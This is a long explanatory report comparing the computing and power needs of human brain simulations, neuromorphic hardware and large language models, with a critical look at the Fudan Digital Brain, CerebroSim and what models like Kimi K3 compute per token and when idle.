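The 1,400 chips that could hold 10^14 synapses would draw about 3.2 megawatts, before cooling and other overheads that typically add 20 to 50%. That is as much power as 160,000 brains use at 20 watts each. The 21,000 chips needed to run the step-by-step version in real time would use as much power as 2.4 million brains, and all of Colossus 2 uses as much as 62 million.

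This comparison is for a copy of the brain's synapses, and the gap is much smaller for arithmetic alone. A Rubin chip does about 7.6 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, that is 5 × 10^13 per joule, about 7 times as many as the chip. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain would be more than 600 times as efficient as the chip, but at 10^13 the chip would be 15 times as efficient as the brain. The common claim that brains are thousands of times more efficient than computers is therefore well supported only for simulating brains, not for doing the work that brains do.

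Most of the extra power a simulation uses goes to computing and moving data that a brain handles in place. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, while a conventional chip has to move the strength from memory to the circuits that use it, then move the new state back.

### Hardware that waits for spikes

Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips are designed to remove that difference. They put small amounts of memory next to many simple processors, which do work for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cuts the computation for a brain emulation by a couple of orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller in dense networks that fire a lot, because keeping track of the spikes takes substantial computation. It is also smaller for neuron models with continuously changing ion channels. A brain at rest or doing routine tasks should suit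 this hardware well because its average firing rate is low.

Hala Point, which Intel built from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips, is about the size of a microwave oven and supports 1.15 billion neurons. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point*, it supports up to 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. The article also repeats Intel's comparison with an owl's brain, which is based only on neuron counts. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has 1,000 to 10,000.

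In 2025 Zhejiang University in China unveiled a larger system, called Darwin Monkey or Wukong. According to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), it has 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts. The system has only about 50 synapses per neuron. The university says the neuron count approaches a macaque's, though the usual count for a rhesus macaque is about 6 billion.

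The biggest design by number of neurons uses SpiNNaker2 chips, which contain many small programmable processors. eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* describes a machine with 5.25 million processors and a thousand neurons on each, or about 5 billion neurons. The largest version on offer would have 10 million processors. Communication is again the limit, because routing spikes fast enough to keep up with real time gets harder as the machine grows.

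Scaling up to a human brain would take 75 Hala Points to reach 86 billion neurons but about 780 to reach 10^14 synapses, and those 780 would draw up to 2 megawatts. Reaching that many synapses would take about a thousand Darwin Monkeys, which would also need 2 megawatts. That is less than the 3.2 megawatts for the Rubin chips, and spike-driven hardware should run closer to real time, but 2 megawatts is still 100,000 times the brain's power.

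So far, these machines have demonstrated how many neurons they can support more than what they can do with them. Ericsson has used Loihi 2 chips to make telecoms equipment more efficient. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that received Hala Point in 2024, planned to use it for problems in device physics, computer architecture and computer science. In Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, a researcher named Aimone explains that neuromorphic programs had to stay small because the hardware was new, and expects the advantage to appear at brain-like scales. Darwin Monkey's developers have run several applications on it and claim that it combines "advanced thinking abilities" with vision, hearing, language and learning. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* adds that they hope neuroscientists will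 use it for simulations. A machine that supports as many neurons as an animal has doesn't necessarily behave like the animal or connect its neurons in the same way.

Some engineers use real neurons instead. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a prototype in Singapore with about 16 million human neurons, but nobody had published performance tests of it.

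### How the old forecasts turned out

Several people have forecast when computers would match the brain, and some of their dates can now be checked. The forecasts don't specify numerical precision, which makes a large difference to the result.

In 1998, Moravec expected cheap machines to reach the brain's 10^14 calculations per second during the 2020s. At late-2026 rack prices, $1,000 buys about 1.6 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, so the forecast has come true on that measure. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $1,000 buys only about 1.2 × 10^12.

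In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a more aggressive forecast, predicting that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2020. He estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2026, $1,000 buys less than a hundredth of that speed, even with 8-bit arithmetic.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave the earliest year for each level of detail. AI Impacts reproduces their dates for three of these levels.

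| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputer | Computer costing $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits in 2022, three years after the earliest date. The next step, 10^22 FLOP/s, looks much further away. LineShine would have to become about 4,500 times faster to reach it by 2033, and the 64-bit record only doubled between 2022 and 2026.

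Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and expects one of Meta's sites to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. That is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits, so a site could well pass 10^22 FLOP/s several years before 2033. But a simulation of ion channels would need more than 8-bit precision, and a Rubin chip is about 500 times slower at 64 bits than at 8.

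The $1 million dates are also likely too late for low-precision arithmetic but could be about right for high precision. A million dollars' worth of a Rubin rack does about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 8 bits, already within a factor of 6 of the spiking-network figure for 2042. At 64 bits it does about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 3,200 times less than that figure.

In 2015 Grace forecast the price of computing that matches the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It then cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. Grace guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years and reach $100 an hour, about the cost of a well-paid person, between 2022 and 2029.

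Computers have passed the $100-an-hour mark in FLOP/s. A Rubin rack that runs for five years costs about $178 an hour before electricity, so $100 an hour buys about 7 × 10^17 8-bit FLOP/s, twice the top of the range that AI Impacts derived from Grace's figures. It is much less certain that computers have passed the mark in TEPS, which measures how fast they follow links across a large network. A tenfold improvement every four years is close to the 9-fold growth in chips' processing speed over the same period. But TEPS depends more on memory and the connections between chips, and the speed of those connections only doubles in four years.

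## Simulations of a human brain at rest

Several teams have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, and one of them, at Fudan University in Shanghai, has fitted its model to scans of a resting person. The model's simulated signal matched the person's real one with a correlation of 0.93. (A correlation of 1 means that two signals rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) This is the most direct evidence on whether a machine can match the brain's internal activity at rest, but it is much weaker than a correlation of 0.93 would normally be, because the researchers tuned the model to the same signal they scored it on.

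### Building the Digital Brain

Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a model called the Digital Brain in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. They built it from scans of one person, Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. They divided his brain into 23,863 voxels, the cubes that make up a scanner image, each 3 millimetres wide, and assigned neurons to each voxel in proportion to its grey matter. The model has 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum. An average cortical voxel has about 834,000 neurons, and an average cerebellar voxel has 42.5 million.

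The long connections are based on diffusion-weighted imaging, a type of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres by measuring how water moves along them. The more fibres it traced between two voxels, the more likely the program was to connect their neurons. Only 0.72% of pairs of voxels were linked. The method doesn't show which way signals travel along a fibre, and it can't detect single neurons. Neurons in each cortical voxel form layers, and the layers are connected according to a published map of the visual cortex of cats. Neurons in each cerebellar voxel connect at random.

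Simulated neurons in the cortex receive 1,000 inputs each and those in the cerebellum 100, while most estimates for real neurons are between 1,000 and 10,000. Multiplying these inputs by the numbers of neurons gives about 23.9 trillion connections, half of the 47.8 trillion synapses that Lu and colleagues report. Each connection probably has both a fast and a slow type of synapse, which the larger figure counts separately.

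The neurons are point neurons, and each one follows the equation

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V_L) + I_synapses + I_noise

where V is the voltage across the membrane and C determines how quickly it can change. The term with g pulls the voltage back towards a resting value, V_L. Incoming spikes add the current I_synapses. Every neuron also receives its own random current, I_noise, which stands in for influences that the model leaves out and helps to keep the network active when nothing is happening.

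A final set of equations turns spikes into a simulated BOLD signal. It treats the small blood vessels in a voxel as a balloon that swells when neurons fire more and shrinks afterwards.

The program drew the individual connections at random, according to probabilities from the scans, and gave each one a random strength between 0 and 1. A real brain's memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, which MRI scans can't measure. The network therefore contains nothing that Feng has learned, and its activity at rest can't include thoughts that draw on Feng's memories.

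### What a second of rest costs

The full network ran on 14,012 GPUs, chips of the same general type that train AI models. With neurons firing about 7 times a second on average, one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute, a real-time factor of 65:

14,012 GPUs × 65 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 253 GPU-hours

A twenty-minute drive home would take almost 22 hours on the whole machine, or about 304,000 GPU-hours.

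The simulation time grew slowly with the firing rate, to 78.8 seconds at 15 Hz and 118.8 seconds at 30 Hz. From 7 to 30 Hz, the number of spikes more than quadrupled, but the time less than doubled. If the trend between 7 and 15 Hz continued at lower rates, a network firing at 1 Hz would still need about 55 seconds. Much of the computation evidently doesn't depend on the number of spikes, so a quieter brain takes only slightly less time to simulate.

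A rate of 7 Hz is also well above what Lennie's energy figures allow for a human cortex. The model's other simplification, the low number of inputs per neuron, partly offsets the high rate. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire 7 times a second receives 7,000 synaptic events a second, the same as a neuron with 7,000 inputs that each fire once a second. The average synaptic traffic is therefore fairly realistic, but the pattern of spikes that produces it isn't.

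### Following a five-minute scan

Feng's resting scan consisted of 400 images taken 0.8 seconds apart, a little over five minutes. The researchers fitted the model to the scan using data assimilation, a family of methods also used in weather forecasting. For each image in turn, the program runs many slightly different copies of the network forward to the time of that image, compares the BOLD signal each copy predicts with the measured one, and shifts the settings towards those of the copies that came closest.

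To simulate the brain at rest, the researchers adjusted the maximum strengths of one fast type of excitatory synapse. There are far too many synapses to tune one by one, so they assumed that all neurons of the same type in the same voxel (or the same layer of it) draw their strengths from one shared distribution, and they estimated only that distribution. They then ran the network again with the resulting series of settings for the whole scan and compared its BOLD signal with Feng's. The simulated signal lagged slightly, so they shifted it by two images, or 1.6 seconds, the shift that gave the highest average correlation. The average correlation over all voxels was then 0.93.

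How impressive is 0.93? BOLD signals change slowly, and the researchers had also filtered Feng's scan to keep only fluctuations between about 0.01 and 0.1 cycles a second. A signal like that hardly changes in 0.8 seconds. If its power is spread evenly over this range, its correlation with itself one image earlier is

[sin(2π × 0.1 × 0.8) − sin(2π × 0.01 × 0.8)] ÷ (2π × 0.09 × 0.8) ≈ 0.95

A program that simulated no neurons and just repeated the previous image would therefore score about 0.95, or a perfect 1 with a time shift like the one the researchers allowed themselves. The Digital Brain does something harder, because it has to produce its signal from spiking neurons and a model of blood flow. But the score mainly shows that the fitting method can make such a network follow recorded activity. A much more informative test would be to fit the model to the first half of a scan, let it run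 freely, and check whether its activity resembled the second half.

Even a perfect BOLD match would be weak evidence that a simulation reproduced the brain's spikes. In an average cortical voxel, 834,000 neurons firing at 7 Hz produce about 4.7 million spikes between one image and the next, and the scanner reduces them to a single value. An enormous number of spike patterns would give the same value. Epp and colleagues found that the BOLD signal can even fall where oxygen use rises. Lu and colleagues accept that a good BOLD fit does little to establish the model's value for neuroscience.

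The model's spikes also only approximate the exact solution of its equations. Over one simulated second, voltages computed in one-millisecond steps differed by around 5% from voltages computed in steps a thousand times finer, and Lu and colleagues note that these errors tend to grow in longer runs. They consider this accurate enough for comparison with a scan. It wouldn't be accurate enough for a model that had to reproduce each neuron's activity, though a real brain is noisy as well.

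### Does the number of neurons matter?

The researchers fitted a network of 200 million neurons with 100 connections each, much smaller than the one in their headline. To build the full network, they kept the same voxels and large-scale wiring, added neurons, and drew the new synapses' strengths from the distributions they had already estimated. They report that larger networks built this way gave highly consistent BOLD signals. The 0.93 therefore seems to come from the fitting, while the run with 86 billion neurons mainly demonstrates speed.

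The full network probably needed too much computing time to fit. Simulating Feng's scan once would take nearly six hours on all 14,012 GPUs, and fitting requires many copies of the network. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, describes the same weakness in spiking models generally, which have now reached the scale of a human hemisphere and beyond but remain poorly suited to fitting individual people. The review favours reduced models that represent the average activity of populations of neurons. If the only target is a BOLD signal, a reduced model may do just as well, and most of the 253 GPU-hours per simulated second go to computing spikes that cannot be checked against any scan.

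On the other hand, the Fudan group found in companion experiments that bigger networks resembled the brain more closely. These models had up to 20 billion neurons and covered the cortex and the structures beneath it, but not the cerebellum. This time the researchers fitted only the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and let its activity drive the rest of the model. The average correlation between simulated and real BOLD signals rose from 0.488 with 1 billion neurons to 0.624 with 20 billion. Functional connectivity between regions also became more realistic as the network grew.

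The two findings are compatible, because the tests were different. When a program adjusts every voxel at every image, it can correct for a small network's defects as it goes. When it adjusts only the thalamus, signals have to travel through the simulated wiring, and in a small network each voxel has fewer neurons over which to average out random noise. The researchers themselves say that averaging may explain part of the improvement. A simple formula for this effect is

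r(N) = r_max ÷ √(1 + c/N)

where N is the number of neurons, r_max is the correlation that an infinitely large network would reach, and c measures the noise. Putting in the two results above gives an r_max of about 0.635. Two results can't test a formula with two unknowns, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the network with 20 billion neurons was already within about 0.01 of its ceiling. Better inputs helped more than size did. When the researchers fitted five regions that process signals from inside the body, including the thalamus, a network of just 1 billion neurons reached 0.668. Part of that gain is presumably automatic, since more of the brain was then fitted and less of it had to be predicted.

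One result suggests that size changes the network's behaviour as well as reducing its noise. Many neuroscientists think the brain operates near a critical point, a balance between order and disorder at which bursts of activity come in all sizes and follow a mathematical pattern called a power law. Networks of 50 million and 200 million neurons didn't show this pattern, but a network of 1 billion did, and one of 5 billion came closer to the critical point. This would be a real difference between networks that can produce similar BOLD signals. However, the researchers fitted the pattern to bursts lasting between 2 and 13 images, a narrow range for establishing a power law.

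The resemblance to Feng's resting activity also declined when the researchers gradually replaced the connections from Feng's scan with connections to neighbouring voxels. This decline is better evidence for the model than the 0.93, because the scrambled networks had the same number of neurons and the same fitted inputs. Large-scale anatomy evidently explains some of the pattern of resting activity, as one would expect, since strongly linked brain regions tend to be active together.

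### Looking at pictures

Lu and colleagues also ran a test in which Feng looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was from 0 to 10. They fitted only the primary visual cortex to this scan, by working out what input currents would reproduce its BOLD signal. They then fed those currents into the network, which otherwise kept its resting settings, and compared the rest of the simulated brain with the rest of Feng's.

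The correlation was over 0.98 in the visual cortex, which they had fitted, and averaged 0.53 across the whole brain. It was 0.79 in the cerebellum, but only 0.37 in the structures beneath the cortex and 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual cortex had higher correlations, so the signal seems to spread along the simulated connections roughly as it does in Feng's brain.

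The 0.53 is the more meaningful of the paper's two main correlations, but it may still overstate how well the model matches the brain. Breathing and slow waves in the blood make BOLD signals rise and fall together across much of the brain. A model that received this shared rhythm through the visual cortex and passed it on would correlate with the scan almost everywhere, even if its neurons behaved nothing like Feng's. The paper also doesn't report how well a much simpler model would have done on the same scan.

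The researchers then used the Digital Brain to rate the pictures, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with Feng's. The ratings came from a statistical formula rather than from the network itself. The researchers trained this formula to predict Feng's ratings from Feng's own brain activity, then applied it to the simulated activity. The simulation used inputs estimated from Feng's scan during the same task, so information about how Feng responded to each picture entered the model through the scan, and the formula recovered some of it. A correlation of 0.575 accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings, and 30 pictures is a small sample.

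In companion experiments, the researchers cut the model's connections from the primary visual cortex to the two main visual pathways, which they couldn't do to Feng. In the hippocampus, the correlation between simulated activity and Feng's real activity fell from 0.493 to 0.408, while the effect on the whole brain was small. Cutting connections to movement areas barely changed the hippocampus. If results like this agreed with what happens in patients with similar damage, they would be good evidence that the model captures causes as well as correlations.

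### Other brain-scale runs

The Digital Brain wasn't the first simulation of its size. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the Fudan project, surveys competing simulations. The table compares some of those with the Digital Brain and two more recent projects.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Basis of the wiring | Seconds to compute one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
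| IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | macaque brain | 388 |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | not listed | known anatomy | 416 or 578 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | one person's scans | 65 |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | macaque brain | 15 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | brain scans | not given |

Japanese researchers ran the cerebellum model on all 82,944 nodes of the K computer, once the world's fastest supercomputer. The Fudan survey lists 416 seconds of computing for each second of activity, and another figure for the run is 578 seconds. The model follows the cerebellum's very regular, layered structure, whereas the Digital Brain treats the same tissue as randomly connected. Simulating a driver's practised movements would presumably require something closer to the Japanese model.

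The macaque model is much smaller but more realistic in one respect, because its neurons have almost 6,000 synapses each. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test new software from a collaboration that includes the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. The model covers 32 vision-related areas of the cortex and represents each by a patch of one square millimetre. It ran in a state that reflects the resting activity of lightly anaesthetised monkeys, which differs from that of an awake person. On 32 GPUs, one second of activity took about 15 seconds to compute. The researchers checked the spikes against an older version of the software, which shows that the new program computes the model correctly but doesn't test whether the model matches real monkey brains.

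The macaque model used about 20 GPU-seconds per billion synapses for each second of activity, and the Digital Brain used about 19. The firing rates and the details of the models differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it gives a rough estimate of the compute needed. At 20 GPU-seconds per billion synapses, a brain with 10^14 synapses would need about 550 GPU-hours for each second of rest, and one with 10^15 would need about 5,500.

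### The cortex-sized run on JUPITER

In January 2026, news reports described a plan to simulate the whole human cortex on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, at Jülich. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, the team behind the plan had shown that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could be scaled up and run on JUPITER.

The largest network simulated in the study behind these reports, by Golosio and colleagues, had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The figure of 20 billion neurons is an extrapolation to a network 87 times larger. To estimate whether bigger networks would fit in memory, the researchers had four GPUs build their share of the network as if thousands of others were building the rest. These tests involved no spikes, so they show that the network could probably be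 built, but not how fast it would run once tens of thousands of GPUs had to exchange spikes. Any neuron could also connect to any other at random, so the network resembled the cortex only in its size and number of connections.

No report of a full run on JUPITER seems to have appeared since. *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, an NVIDIA post about a mid-2026 supercomputing conference, describes four projects on the machine. The one about the brain is CytoNet, an AI model rather than a simulation, which learned to map the arrangement of cells from images of 21 post-mortem brains.

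A different machine, China's LineShine, has since run a simulation larger than the planned one. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used it to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the first of these runs to reach the low estimate of the number of synapses in a human brain. The run sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range for the whole brain. This was only about 1% of its processors' peak speed, because memory and communication limited the run.

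Feng and colleagues got around the memory limit by not storing the synapses. Each time a neuron fires, the program regenerates its connections and their strengths using a random-number generator that starts from the same seed. In tests on a small part of the network, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to about a fifth. Regenerating synapses works only if they never change, which rules out learning, and only for wiring that a random procedure can produce. It cannot reproduce the measured connections of a particular person's brain, so it is of little use for emulation, although it made the largest simulation feasible.

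The CerebroSim team designed the model to reproduce resting activity in healthy people and in people with epilepsy. The team's evidence so far is two plots showing the spikes of 5,638 neurons, which fire steadily in the healthy version and more irregularly in the epileptic one. The paper gives about 2,900 seconds of computing time for the main part of the run, but apparently not how much brain activity that covered, so the simulation's speed can't be compared with real time. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals, and hope that better models of blood flow will close it.

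Another project used its computing power for detail rather than size. In 2025, a team that included the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, simulated a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and the Allen Institute supplied the blueprint from databases of real cells and connections. According to Feng and colleagues, the simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, or about one for every 62 neurons. A human cortex has about 1,800 times as many neurons, so simulating one this way is far out of reach.

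### What an emulation still lacks

All of these human-scale models base their fine wiring on statistics. An emulation of a particular brain would need its connectome, the complete map of which neurons connect to which. Biologists have complete connectomes for the roundworm and the fruit fly. Models that use them can do things the human-scale networks can't. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the fly's wiring, with over 100,000 neurons, successfully predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

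The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Data for a whole human brain at this resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (billion terabytes), although the best compression could cut that by a factor of about 100. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons would probably cost more because they are much bigger than those of larval zebrafish. Reconstructing them all for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron.

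Mapping also destroys the brain. Technicians have to preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them under a microscope, so they can map a brain only after death. The images show little of the molecules that determine each synapse's strength, so a connectome alone leaves many of the model's settings unknown.

Recordings of a living brain could determine some of those settings, but they are even further from complete. The best recordings reach about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish and about half of those in a roundworm, mostly with methods too slow to catch single spikes. Recordings of a million mouse neurons cover roughly 1% of the brain, and human recordings sample tiny volumes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that physical limits may eventually cap how many neurons anyone can record at once. That limit matters more for emulation than the cost of mapping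 does, because a dead brain can be preserved and mapped later with better microscopes.

Passive recording often isn't enough to work out how neurons are connected, because two networks with different connections can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers usually have to disturb some neurons and watch the others. They can do this with light in animals, but in people they can do little more than apply magnetic pulses.

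Researchers have not agreed on how to recognise a successful emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour and responses to disturbances as well as predictions of activity. Since a free-running copy of a resting brain would soon drift away from the original, a fair test would compare the statistical patterns of their activity. Given the activity from a simulation of Feng, the connectivity method that Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues used to match people's scans should identify Feng among other people. In the companion experiments, the correlation between simulated and real connectivity was 0.551, but without a comparison with other people's scans, we can't tell whether the model resembles Feng in particular or just people in general.

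### How far away it is

Researchers in the field commonly expect human brain emulation to be a few decades away, and the obstacles Zanichelli and colleagues describe are consistent with this. They present recording 100 million neurons at once, roughly a whole mouse brain, as a challenge for the coming decade, and current mapping projects aim at 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could make a difference. AI has already made mapping much faster by doing most of the tracing that people used to do by hand, and further progress could make a human connectome possible years sooner. It's less clear that AI could speed up recording as much, because the main difficulty there is getting signals out of living tissue. Even with more funding and better AI, a complete scan of a human brain by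 the end of 2031 looks very unlikely.

Researchers disagree about how much brain-sized simulations can teach us. Markus Diesmann, who works on the JUPITER project, argues that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones", according to Futurism. The Fudan results on critical behaviour give this claim some support. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematician at the University of Sussex who helped develop the technique of regenerating synapses on GPUs, objects that "We can't actually build brains". The objection seems right about every simulation so far, because adding neurons doesn't supply the connections specific to a particular person's brain.

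A newer approach is to train a model on brain recordings without reproducing the brain's wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a project announced in November plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Doubts remain about whether this is feasible and how useful the result would be. Such a model would be a simulation rather than an emulation, but it might still suit this purpose better than the Digital Brain does, since it could be tested on recordings it had never seen. Data collection would end in late 2031 at the earliest, so even if the project goes to plan, the model would be finished at about the end of the near term.

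## What language models compute in routine work and when idle

Brain simulations are slow and contain nothing that a particular person has learned. Language models look nothing like a brain inside, but they already do a large share of the work people do with words. They also do no computing when they have no request to answer, whereas a resting brain uses nearly as much energy as a busy one.

### One word-piece at a time

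A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are mostly whole words and parts of words. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens. To produce the next token, the program turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and sends them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by its weights and passes on the result. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. It saves some intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again each time.

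Developers set a language model's weights during training, and the weights don't change while the model is in use. Anything the model carries from one token to the next is therefore in the text, or in intermediate results that the program could recalculate from the text.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company's guide to one of its models, gives an example in which a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and gives the user three of them. If the user then asks for the other two, the model can name them only because the user's software sends the earlier reasoning back with the new question. Without that reasoning, the two numbers would be lost, and the model would presumably make up new ones.

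### The computing behind a sentence

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so its size is public. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (nearly all of them weights), but only 104 billion are active for each token. Almost every layer contains 896 groups of weights called experts, and a small routing step chooses 16 of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the amount of computation grows with the number of active parameters, while the amount of knowledge a model can store grows with the total.

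Each active weight needs about one multiplication and one addition, so one token takes

2 × 1.04 × 10^11 ≈ 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives K3's output speed as 32.9 tokens per second, which makes

2.1 × 10^11 × 32.9 ≈ 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists a slightly higher speed of 39 tokens per second, or about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Both results are just below 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15.

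The calculation leaves out a cost that grows with the length of the conversation. In some layers, the model compares each new token with every earlier one. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts this cost at 4 FLOP for each layer, each "head" (a separate set of comparisons), each number in a head and each earlier token. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, 24 of K3's 93 layers make the full comparison, and K3 has 96 heads of 128 numbers:

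4 × 24 × 96 × 128 ≈ 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP per earlier token

After 10,000 tokens, comparing the next token with the earlier ones adds only about 6% to the computation it needs. But K3 accepts up to about a million tokens, and at that length the comparisons take six times as much computation as everything else. If the speed stayed the same, K3 would then need about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Reading a long document takes additional computation, because each of its tokens needs its own forward pass.

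K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *JFinBench* (2026), a test that uses Japanese financial certification exams. The developers of the leading American models don't publish their models' sizes, so we can only guess. Taboga lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 73.4 tokens per second. If it had ten times K3's active parameters, it would need about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s at that speed, still well below 10^15.

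These results make the lower part of Carlsmith's range more believable. K3 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and can write software for long stretches with little supervision. A machine evidently doesn't need 10^15 FLOP/s to do much of what educated people do at a desk. However, Carlsmith's estimate was for everything a brain can do, including seeing, moving and learning, and K3 moves and learns little or not at all.

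### Easy requests and hard ones

A forward pass through K3 takes about the same arithmetic whether the next token belongs to a shopping list or a proof. Hard questions take more computation because the model writes more reasoning tokens before it answers. K3 has settings that control how much it reasons. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*, the answer begins after about 74 seconds on the highest setting and about 6 seconds on the lowest. In *JFinBench*, every model with a higher setting cost more and scored higher when using it.

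The amount of computing a language model does can vary tenfold or more between an easy request and a hard one, while a brain's energy use rises by about 5% at most. Someone who wanted low running costs during routine work would prefer a machine that varies its computing as the language model does. Some research models also vary the computing for each token, so that easy tokens skip the network's later layers.

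### Why parameters are not synapses

The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, about 36 to 360 times as many as K3 has parameters. People often use this ratio to argue that models are still much smaller than brains, but synapses and parameters are only loosely comparable. A parameter is one fixed number, which K3 mostly stores in about 4 bits. A synapse's strength holds about 5 bits, but a synapse also tires and recovers, sometimes fails to release any neurotransmitter, and changes as the brain learns.

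The ratio varies enormously depending on what we count. The networks that Aizenbud and colleagues trained to copy single neurons had about 15 million weights each, so copying all 86 billion neurons that way would take more than 10^18 parameters, nearly half a million times as many as K3 has. But at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, a person would take in less than 4 gigabytes in a century. K3's weights take up several hundred times as much, about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. That fits K3's ability to discuss more subjects than any one person.

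Parameter counts are more useful for comparing language models with one another. Among the nine open-weight models in *JFinBench*, larger ones generally scored higher (a correlation of 0.82). But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, with roughly half a trillion parameters, beat three models with about a trillion, and further training by Moonshot put K3.1 Pro 3.5 points ahead of K3, which is the same size. Since size predicts ability imperfectly even among language models, it is a weak basis for comparing a language model with a brain.

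### After the last token

When K3 finishes an answer, the computing for that user stops, and the chips process other people's requests or sit idle. The weights stay in memory, and memory chips use a little power to keep refreshing their contents. That power is perhaps a computer's closest equivalent to the energy a neuron uses to stay charged. If the user comes back an hour later, the software sends the text of the conversation again, and the model continues from it. The hour's gap doesn't change the model's input unless the software adds the time.

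Someone could keep a model running at little expense. K3's output costs $15 per million tokens, so generating text throughout a twenty-minute drive would produce about 39,000 tokens, or 30,000 words, for around 60 cents. Models are idle between requests because their developers built them to answer requests, and few customers would pay for the 30,000 words.

A model left running would also be limited by its context window. At 32.9 tokens per second, K3 would fill its million-token window in a little under nine hours, and the software would then have to discard or summarize some of the text. A person can't keep a verbatim record of a day either, but the brain sorts out what to keep without anyone having to program it.

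### Parts of AI that resemble ongoing activity

Several recent models contain loops. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released Inkling 2 Mini. It has 24 layers in four blocks of six, and every token goes through the middle two blocks three times, according to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a Russian technology site's report. The developers also tested a research version with an adjustable number of passes on problems it had to solve without writing out any reasoning. Going from one pass to three raised the length of problem it could handle from 16 to 37 seconds (presumably the time a person would need). On a test of chained logical steps, it kept improving up to ten passes, although the developers had trained it on no more than five.

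These loops let a model do more work on each token without more parameters. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, plays down the excitement about them because they simply reuse some layers. The loops end when the token is ready and don't run when there is no text to process, so they are more like thinking longer about a word than like the brain's activity at rest.

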